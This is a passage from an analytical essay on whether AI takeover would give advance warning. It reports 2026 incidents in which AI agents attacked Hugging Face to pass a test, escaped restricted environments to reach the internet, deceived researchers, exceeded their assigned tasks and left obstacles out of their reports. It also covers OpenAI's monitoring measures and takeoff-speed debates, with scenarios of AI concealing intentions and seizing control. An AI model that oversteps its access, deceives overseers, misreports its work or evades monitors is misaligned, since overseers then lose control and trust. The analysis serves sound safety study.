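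The best argument for expecting a warning is that some AI systems may have reason to act early. Waiting makes sense only for a system that expects to be in a stronger position later. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month with a model with different goals might prefer a 2 per cent chance of success now to no chance. Weak systems may also misjudge their abilities. If 50 different systems had hidden goals, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of making a clumsy attempt that people noticed, the chance of at least one such attempt would be about 92 per cent. But systems with similar training might make similar decisions, in which case all 50 might wait.

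Some past warnings also led to quick action. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government did not publicly admit the accident until 28 April, after fallout set off radiation alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Five months after the explosion, governments had adopted two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

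Chernobyl is about as favourable a case for the objection as there could be. The harm crossed borders, foreign instruments could measure it, and everyone agreed on what radiation was. An AI incident may have none of these features. Even after Chernobyl, the first treaties dealt with reporting accidents, which was much easier to agree on than changing how governments ran their reactors.

### What companies did in 2026

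By 2026, OpenAI was no longer responding to the warning signs with the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares had attributed to humanity in 2025. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then restored these uses gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold.

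The pause gave OpenAI time to change how it monitored its models. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the burden of proof that staff applied to the agents' messages in June. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

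OpenAI found that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 7 August it said it would slow Astra's development and release until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first such commitment over hacking by a leading AI company.

Most of these measures ended within weeks.

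| Response | Began or became public | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September | 27 days |
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | Training resumed | 2 weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned training run | Announced 18 August | OpenAI started the run on 28 August | 10 days after the announcement |
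| Pause in training the most capable models | 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | 50 days |

The reversals do not show that the responses were empty, since a pause to repair something should end once the repair is done. It is harder to establish who checks the repair. OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days. The public did not learn that it had ended until 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. METR and Redwood said that they had not verified OpenAI's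 fixes for the weaknesses they had found in their review.

For three weeks, anyone outside OpenAI who was counting on the pause was relying on one that had already ended. OpenAI had not promised to announce the restart in advance, but a warning shot protects people only while the response to it lasts, and outsiders could not tell when the response had ended.

The shelved release is a better test because it concerned the model's behaviour as well as its containment. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on how it told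 users about the work it had done.

OpenAI gave up a major release because its model misbehaved in tests, before the model had caused any known harm outside the company. People who hope for useful warnings would want to see this response.

Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the replacement for GPT-6.1, more often leaves out obstacles it met when it describes its work. This is close to one of the faults OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed the fault but still released Astra, its first public model to meet its "High" threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, and it has built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks.

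Competition makes longer pauses difficult. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to coordinate on how fast they advance, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Nine weeks later, days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and said the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

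### What governments did

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from unfair or deceptive business practices, took the main enforcement action in the United States. It confirmed an industry-wide investigation on 30 September and sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

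The investigation has not been reversed, but investigators may be looking for something else. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the logs showed AI systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, the incidents are ordinary cases of companies releasing or testing faulty products, and consumer law may suit them well. Yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, so a system can follow an instruction and still do something nobody asked for. An official who assumes that a system following instructions cannot also be acting on its own could miss the failure that a warning shot is supposed to reveal.

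President Trump preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls on models, a team to check that they work, and an outside auditor. A committee of each company's board would also review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

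Nobody has withdrawn the accord, but at first it had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and companies agreed on some dates on 3 December. The companies are to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, three months after signing, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards "will aim" to review compliance by the same date.

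A less prominent measure may be more useful. A task force that Ferguson helps to lead ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The Australian prime minister's office did not hear of the Medicare breach for 92 days. If companies obey the order, a delay like that should be much less likely, at least for American officials. Like the first treaties after Chernobyl, the order deals with reporting accidents, and companies can report only what they have found.

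The Lemoine effect predicts that each new disclosure brings a weaker response. That had not clearly happened by December. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a news report mentioned this in one sentence at the end, though the number would have been astonishing a year earlier. But regulators were doing more in the autumn than in July. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information. People familiar with the plans said the decision might wait until January, six months after the attack on Hugging Face.

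## Does continuous AI progress give advance warning of a takeover?

The incidents of 2026 did prompt governments to act, but over months. Whether that is fast enough depends on how long AI systems take to get from causing minor harm to being able to seize control. One version of the objection holds that this will take years, because AI improves continuously, without sudden jumps. The argument has five steps:

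1. Before any AI system can take control, there is a slightly weaker one.
2. Somebody uses the weaker system, because it is valuable.
3. Its use has large effects on the economy and on armed forces, which people notice.
4. Some of these systems misbehave, and the harm they do grows with their power.
5. Power and harm therefore rise together, in view, and people have time to respond.

If AI progress is continuous, a slightly weaker system almost by definition comes before one that could take over, but it could come three years or only an afternoon earlier. Its developer might also keep it private, so that outsiders see none of its effects. A system that has reason to wait may do no harm until it is stronger.

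### Christiano's slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, makes the best-known case for continuous progress. It defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Bostrom's categories, as described in an AI Impacts study of possible precedents, are different. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and moderate if it lasts months or years, so he would class Christiano's slow takeoff as moderate.

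Christiano chose output as his measure because he thought it a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, he expects AI that could produce growth of perhaps 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that could produce 100 per cent, with a gap of "years rather than months or decades".

His main reason is that a crude version of a technology is usually easier to build than a good one, and nearly as useful. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits. He also expects heavy investment to use up the easy gains, so a big jump is most likely where few people have tried hard. Computer Go was such a field, because individual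 programmers had worked on it until a large laboratory took it on.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to continuous progress, because our ancestors went from the abilities of apes to spaceflight in very little evolutionary time. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas AI developers will try to make every system as useful as they can.

Christiano gave a rough timeline when he and Yudkowsky debated the post in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said that once AI contributes as much to a field as humans do, its impact might take about a year to double, not weeks. Later doublings could take six months, then three. If each took half as long as the one before, all of them would fit into 24 months. Anyone who waited for the first doubling to finish before acting would have only 12 months left.

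### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that every dangerous system would have a predecessor, but denied that one with 95 per cent of the technology would have even 10 per cent of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

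He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons would shrink to about one 22,000th of its original size at a factor of 0.999, but grow to about 22,000 times that size at 1.001. A tiny, continuous change in the factor can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows exponentially.

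When Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium, and predicted roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. They had warning because they knew which quantity to track. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI, and world economic output would be a poor substitute.

Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a powerful AI no longer needed anyone's permission, because he thought rules and institutions hold the economy back more than a lack of cleverness does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely matters when approval takes much longer, and an AI that could build houses would still need planning permission. Christiano replied that some countries would let people build factories, solar panels and robots even if others refused.

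The fourth step in the argument for continuity, that harm grows with power, faces a different difficulty. Suppose an AI system can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. According to Yudkowsky, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. A slightly better system that could hide everything might act, so a gradual improvement in concealment could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. If an early system started avoiding whatever its operators disliked, they would probably think its training had worked.

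Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view led to too few predictions about events before the end for anyone to test it. They did agree on one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. Before the result, Christiano wrote in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that losing might raise his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

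He lost. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. But Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. If so, there was no jump at the contest itself. AI had still improved faster than a careful forecaster expected, which shortens the warning whether or not progress is smooth.

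### Davidson's estimate

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model of how fast a continuous takeoff might be. It relies on "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing used to train an AI with the quality of the training methods. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published the work, Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value.

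The model then simulates how long the largest training run would take to grow by that much. As AI becomes more profitable, companies spend more on chips and research. AI systems also do a growing share of the research, which speeds it up further. The median result was three years, which implies that effective compute would grow more than twentyfold each year.

Progress in Davidson's model is continuous but can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely.

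Davidson used his judgement to adjust the model's results and stressed that his probabilities could easily change. The probabilities are conditional on AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a professional arriving by 2100.

| What Davidson measured | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 to 100 per cent of cognitive tasks in the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
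| The same, if human-level AI needs 100,000 times less training than his median guess | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| From 20 to 100 per cent of tasks in AI research alone | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The second row is the most concerning because the easier human-level AI is to build, the sooner it will arrive and the less warning there will be.

These figures describe what AI could do, not what people use it for. Davidson thought that if people could trust the systems, use might take about ten years to spread from 20 per cent of tasks to more than 95 per cent. He also gave a 15 per cent chance that when AI became able to disempower humanity, it would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy, equivalent to automating about 6 per cent of cognitive work. By his estimate, a large economic effect would probably come first, which supports Christiano. But a 15 per cent chance that it wouldn't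 is high if people are relying on it as a warning.

His later work moved towards a faster takeoff. In 2025 he and Tom Houlden estimated how quickly AI would progress once it had fully automated research on AI software. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. That paper starts from a later point than the 2023 model, so its figures supplement the earlier ones instead of replacing them.

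### How much time continuity buys

A simple calculation shows how a slow takeoff, as Christiano defines it, would look to people living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI output is a perfect substitute for human output and triples every year. In the table, human output stays fixed at 100.

| Years until AI output equals human output | AI output | Growth of the whole economy over the next year |
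|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 3 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% |

The economy almost doubles over the first four years, and would more than double with ordinary human growth included. It then doubles again in one year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet AI adds only about 2 percentage points to growth in the first year, which could look like an ordinary good year. By the time statisticians published a growth figure that nobody could explain away, AI would be about two years from matching all human output.

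Control depends on influence more than on output, but similar arithmetic applies. Suppose AI systems hold 1 per cent of the influence that decides who governs. Their share cannot keep doubling past 50 per cent, so suppose instead that the ratio of their share to everyone else's doubles at a fixed pace. To reach a 50 per cent share, that ratio must rise 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1, which takes 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 99).

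METR's measurements suggest two possible paces for AI progress. METR estimates the length of task that AI systems complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates were closer to four months. The slowest pace in the table is one year, Christiano's guess for how long AI's impact would take to double.

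| Share when people recognise the trend | Doublings left before 50% | At 89 days each | At four months each | At one year each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 19 months | 26 months | 6.6 years |
| 10% | 3.2 | 9 months | 13 months | 3.2 years |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5 months | 6 months | 1.6 years |

The top row shows the most warning that continuity can offer, and it requires people to recognise the trend while AI's influence is still tiny. At the fastest pace, a whole doubling would happen in the 92 days that the Australian prime minister's office took to hear of the Medicare breach. Even three years is shorter than the eight that governments took to agree a reactor safety treaty after Chernobyl.

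The starting figure matters little, since a true share of 2 per cent instead of 1 would shorten the warning by only one doubling. The 50 per cent threshold is more doubtful, because plotters have carried out coups while commanding far less than half a country's forces. On the other hand, the calculation treats all AI systems as one side. If ten unconnected systems shared the total, none would be close to control.

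A fixed pace also assumes that people put new systems to use steadily. Christiano himself thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day began to. A long pause in using AI systems could cause a hard takeoff if developers kept improving them in the meantime.

The weakest assumption is that an AI system's influence doubles as fast as the length of the tasks it can complete. A system that can finish a 16-hour programming job instead of an 8-hour one does not have twice as much influence over a government ministry, because people decide what it is allowed to run, and they may decide slowly. Experience since 2024 gives some idea of how far use lags behind ability.

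### Capability and the economy since 2024

METR's earlier estimate, covering 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, so both recent figures show an acceleration. But world output was still growing at roughly 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, with no sign of the extra growth in the table's first row, let alone the 19 per cent that a four-year doubling requires.

Investment is the exception. Annual capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has almost tripled since 2024. The increase in 2026 alone, about $320 billion, equals about 1 per cent of the US economy, though some of it is spent on imported chips and sites abroad. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, though they made up only about 4 per cent of the economy. That figure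 overstates how much of the growth depended on AI, because without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

This spending buys AI capacity, and it would count towards output even if nobody used the servers. The effects of using AI are harder to detect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard followed 25,000 Danish workers in jobs that chatbots could help with, and found that they saved about 3 per cent of their time. Their data, which ran to 2024, ruled out an average effect of more than 1 per cent on earnings or recorded hours. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the trial is better evidence of how well people judge AI's effect on their speed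 than of what today's AI can do.

American output per hour grew by more than 2 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019, and economists disagree about how much AI contributed. In Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4 per cent in autumn 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. The share was about 18 per cent under a broader question introduced later that year, and it has risen since. Investors' reaction to the four companies' third-quarter results showed that they were still unsure in late 2026 whether the spending would pay off.

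Investment has run ahead of the measured benefits, adoption has risen steadily from a low base, and growth in output has trailed capability by a wide margin. These trends partly support both sides of the 2021 debate. Christiano expected enormous spending, rising prices for chips and other inputs, and soaring valuations before AI became decisive. Yudkowsky said that investment and revenue in the trillions sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The four companies alone have now spent more than a trillion dollars in three years, although revenues are nowhere near that. But Yudkowsky also expected growth to stay on trend, and so far it has.

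The lag is partly reassuring because an AI system that nobody has put to work has little influence, so the 19-month figure is probably too short for the economy as a whole. But the lag also means that people judge AI by old systems. If businesses took two years to put a new ability to use, and the length of tasks AI could handle doubled every four months, the effects visible in the economy would come from systems six doublings behind the newest, which could handle tasks only one sixty-fourth as long. Kokotajlo has argued that economic output is the wrong thing to watch because the point of no return may come before growth speeds up.

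AI systems' influence could keep pace with their abilities most easily inside AI companies. These companies need no regulator's approval to let a new system write their code or choose their experiments, and Davidson expected them to automate their own research before the rest of the economy automated anything comparable. If AI systems made most of a company's research decisions, its published accounts might not show faster growth until it sold what the systems had built.

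## Can control change hands suddenly while AI improves smoothly?

Even if AI improves smoothly and outsiders can follow its progress, they may not be able to tell who is in control. The argument from continuity relies on control shifting in step with ability, so that people see it slipping away a little at a time. But control may depend on passing a threshold, in which case a small gain in power could change the outcome all at once. Or control may shift gradually without anyone measuring it.

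### A threshold in a smooth rise

A shareholder who raises her stake in a company from 49 to 51 per cent buys only 2 per cent of the shares, but under ordinary voting rules she can then choose the whole board. People can find out because the company keeps a shareholder register. A country has no such register, and control of it depends on several functions at once.

Suppose AI systems do a growing share of the work in four of these functions: electricity, communications, payments and the armed forces. Suppose also that people can no longer run a function without AI systems once those systems do more than half the work, and that a government can no longer overrule them once it needs them for electricity, communications, and either payments or the armed forces. The numbers in the table are invented, and each share rises by the same number of points every year.

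| Year | Electricity | Communications | Payments | Armed forces | Average | Who would win a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 45% | 24% | 9% | 27% | People |
| 1 | 36% | 50% | 29% | 13% | 32% | People |
| 2 | 42% | 55% | 34% | 17% | 37% | People |
| 3 | 48% | 60% | 39% | 21% | 42% | People |
| 4 | 54% | 65% | 44% | 25% | 47% | People |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 49% | 29% | 52% | People |
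| 6 | 66% | 75% | 54% | 33% | 57% | AI systems |

The average rises by 5 points every year, including the year control changes hands. It passes 50 per cent a year earlier, without any change of control. In year 6 people still do two-thirds of the work in the armed forces, so a general looking only at her own service would see no cause for alarm. An official who knew the right combination of functions could see in year 5 that payments were the last safeguard. In reality nobody knows the combination, or how much of a function people can hand over before they can no longer take it back. Like the earlier doubling calculation, the model treats all the AI systems as one side.

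The switch would also be less sharp than in the table, because people could run a half-automated grid badly for a while. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) suggested rating countries' ability to wage war the way chess players are rated. A chess player rated 400 points above her opponent has about a 90 per cent chance of winning, and he put Germany about 400 points above Poland in 1939.

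If AI systems started 400 points weaker than humanity and gained 100 points a year, their chance of winning an open conflict would rise from 9 per cent to 50 per cent in four years and to 91 per cent in eight. If they gained 100 points a month, the rise to 91 per cent would take eight months. The chance rises smoothly in both cases. But a conflict happens once and has one winner, and if nobody starts one, people never see what the chance was.

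### Why economic growth may come too late

Christiano measured takeoff by world output. Kokotajlo replied in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that faster growth and the point of no return would each follow, after a delay, from AI gaining particular abilities, and that the abilities and the delays could be different for each. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together has to show that the abilities and the delays are the same.

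Suppose AI learns to run factories in 2030, and growth visibly speeds up in 2035. Suppose it learns to win over governments in 2032, and the point of no return follows in 2033. The point of no return then comes two years before the visible growth, although the ability that caused it appeared later. These dates are invented, but Kokotajlo gave reasons to expect a longer delay for growth. Companies have to design and test new products, build factories and overcome established competitors. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than workers in many different jobs, whereas one system that costs a million dollars a day could be enough to guide a political faction.

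Kokotajlo listed eight kinds of scenario in which the point of no return comes first, and added a ninth for any he had missed. In one, AI systems carry out a political or military takeover, which can be quick, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In another, an AI system only has to neutralise its opponents, whom he described as a small group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If its developers' safety method had failed, the system would need to persuade officials that the method had worked. Respected people would probably already be saying so, and the system could support them.

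Some of his scenarios don't require a scheming AI. A company or government that dismisses the risk might use its AI to win the argument. Superpowers might keep their best AI secret, as in a cold war, so that it never reached the wider economy. AI might help someone cause a catastrophe before it transformed industry. Research tools might improve so fast that a later generation took humanity past the point of no return before an earlier one had affected economic growth.

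His most useful example is an AI that is as capable as a person but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. It is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. Its cost later falls, and growth speeds up gradually enough to count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, but all the economic warning signs appear after humans have lost control.

Kokotajlo cites the European conquests as a historical precedent. World output grew on roughly its old trend until around 1850, when it began to rise much faster. Yet by 1700, he wrote, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. He thought it was fairly clear by then that Westerners would come to dominate the world.

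That date is too early for much of Asia. The English East India Company fought the Mughal Empire from 1686 to 1690, lost, and had to ask for a pardon. Qing China was also far too strong for any European power to conquer. The Americas are a better case, but the conquered peoples there knew what was happening. The precedent shows that a transfer of power can fail to appear in economic statistics, but not that it can go unnoticed by everyone.

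Kokotajlo did not claim his arguments were conclusive. He thought the point of no return might come before growth sped up, at the same time, or years later, and he warned against relying heavily on historical analogies. He also accepted that there could be other warnings even if growth figures looked normal. In one of his scenarios, profitable AI products and minor disasters alarm everyone for years, while slow deployment keeps growth near 3 per cent until it leaps to 300 per cent.

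One objection is that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be dangerous, so at least some extra growth should come before a point of no return. Kokotajlo answered that AI might have to automate about 30 per cent of human tasks to speed up growth, and that these could already include enough tasks to make a point of no return possible. His reply shows that the order is uncertain, but not which order is more likely. Davidson's later figures suggest that growth would probably speed up first.

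Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than output. Investors react years before output changes. But share prices reflect expected profit, and a company's shares could be worth just as much whether people or AI systems directed it.

### Pulling ahead of everyone else

Gradual progress shared among many projects also reassures people because it suggests that any project trying to dominate would face others almost as strong. Kokotajlo challenged this in a 2019 essay. He estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that, even in a gradual takeoff, one AI project or system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to take over the world if it chose to.

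He accepted Christiano's expectation that the transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it ran 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would.

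Technology companies sometimes have leads of that length. A leading AI company could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use its own secret ideas along with everything its rivals published. Secrets would also be easier to keep for a few years inside one company than for decades across a whole economy. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

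Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the world produces one unit of new ideas a year, and the leader is three units, or three years, ahead. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, rivals can produce three units in under four months, so the leader would need to hoard 30 units to stay three years ahead. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

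The correction strengthens the objection, because the faster general progress becomes, the less any head start helps. The objection has exceptions, however. Kokotajlo thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage. He imagined the company's own AI systems taking it over, and the company then taking over the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, rather than fighting the war against the United States that he thought others had wrongly pictured. Rivals only months behind in technology might be unable to undo that.

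### When the measurements go wrong

Christiano, whose definition Kokotajlo criticised, had described a loss of control that nobody could date. The first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* argues that machine learning will help people most with goals that are easy to measure, because it is good at finding strategies that raise a score. It will help far more with reducing reported crime than with preventing crime, and far more with increasing people's wealth on paper than with increasing their real control over resources.

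At first, people would notice when a measure had become misleading and replace it. As AI systems took on more of the work, finding and fixing bad measures would become too complicated for people, who would hand that over as well. A police force run this way might hide its failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense of security. Investors might own ever more valuable companies while advisers fooled them into thinking their decisions mattered.

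This weakens the objection more than a lack of data would, because the AI systems are working to improve the same figures people would check. Looking prosperous is an easily measured goal. People would actually get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong, since the process would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano thought there might never be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

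The second half of the essay considers AI systems that might seek influence for its own sake. Early on, their best way to gain it would be to be useful and look harmless. There would be occasional failures, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing. Eventually society would cross a threshold, depending on so many AI systems that it could not recover if they all failed together. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure, which a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might set off. He added that if people had been good at stopping small failures, they might never have seen a medium-sized one beforehand.

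That ending would probably be destructive and obvious, but by then it would be too late to correct. Christiano also described a quiet version, in which generals one day give an order and the automated forces ignore it. The generals would probably panic and respond strongly, then find that their response depended on the same systems. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said "the ship has sailed" once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that did not want people to reverse the change.

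### How people could lose influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people vote, shop and protest, but mainly because those systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, this less visible protection disappears, even if no AI system seeks power.

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI systems did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers. Competition would discourage human oversight, and firms and students would stop investing in skills that AI was about to replace.

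Ideologies have needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. This was a crude safeguard. AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology might survive with few human followers. AI could also test variations of a message much faster than people could learn to resist it.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers and police, and some of these people may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to the "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was.

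A defender of the objection might expect these systems to correct one another, with governments taxing AI companies and sharing out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem, because citizens who live on state payments have an income but have lost the leverage they had when their taxes funded the state.

Familiar economic figures, such as wages and wealth, could also mislead people. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. For wealth, suppose that people's holdings grow by 20 per cent a year while total wealth, which AI systems increasingly own or direct, grows by 50 per cent. After ten years people would be about six times as rich, so their bank balances would not reveal that their share of total wealth had fallen from 100 per cent to about 11 per cent.

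David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a historical parallel in an interview with Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of them had little part in the new source of wealth. Kings likewise went from absolute power to being figureheads. Both groups could follow events and kept their titles. But power passed to other people, who still needed workers and soldiers, so the parallel is weak evidence of what would happen if power passed to AI.

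### What the critics say

The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), first argues that people would still own the companies and machines after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners, and if they did, governments could tax those wages. Competition does not obviously push AI systems to own property, since an owner can let an AI invest freely and still keep the profits. If that is right, the 11 per cent in the example could not happen, because only people would own the rest.

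On this view, the real danger is that a few people end up with nearly everything. The critic cannot see how dozens of political leaders and company heads, each with a truthful and superintelligent adviser, would compete so fiercely that they all lost power, since they would be few enough to make a deal. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

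Much therefore depends on how well the advisers behave. Christiano's deceived investors own their shares on paper but control nothing, so ownership would not protect them. But their advisers are misaligned, so the example supports the critic's claim that most versions of the story rely on misalignment somewhere. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the critic with the example of the landed aristocracy, who lost power even though they began with most of the capital. The answer is only partial because aristocrats could not hire advisers who foresaw the Industrial Revolution.

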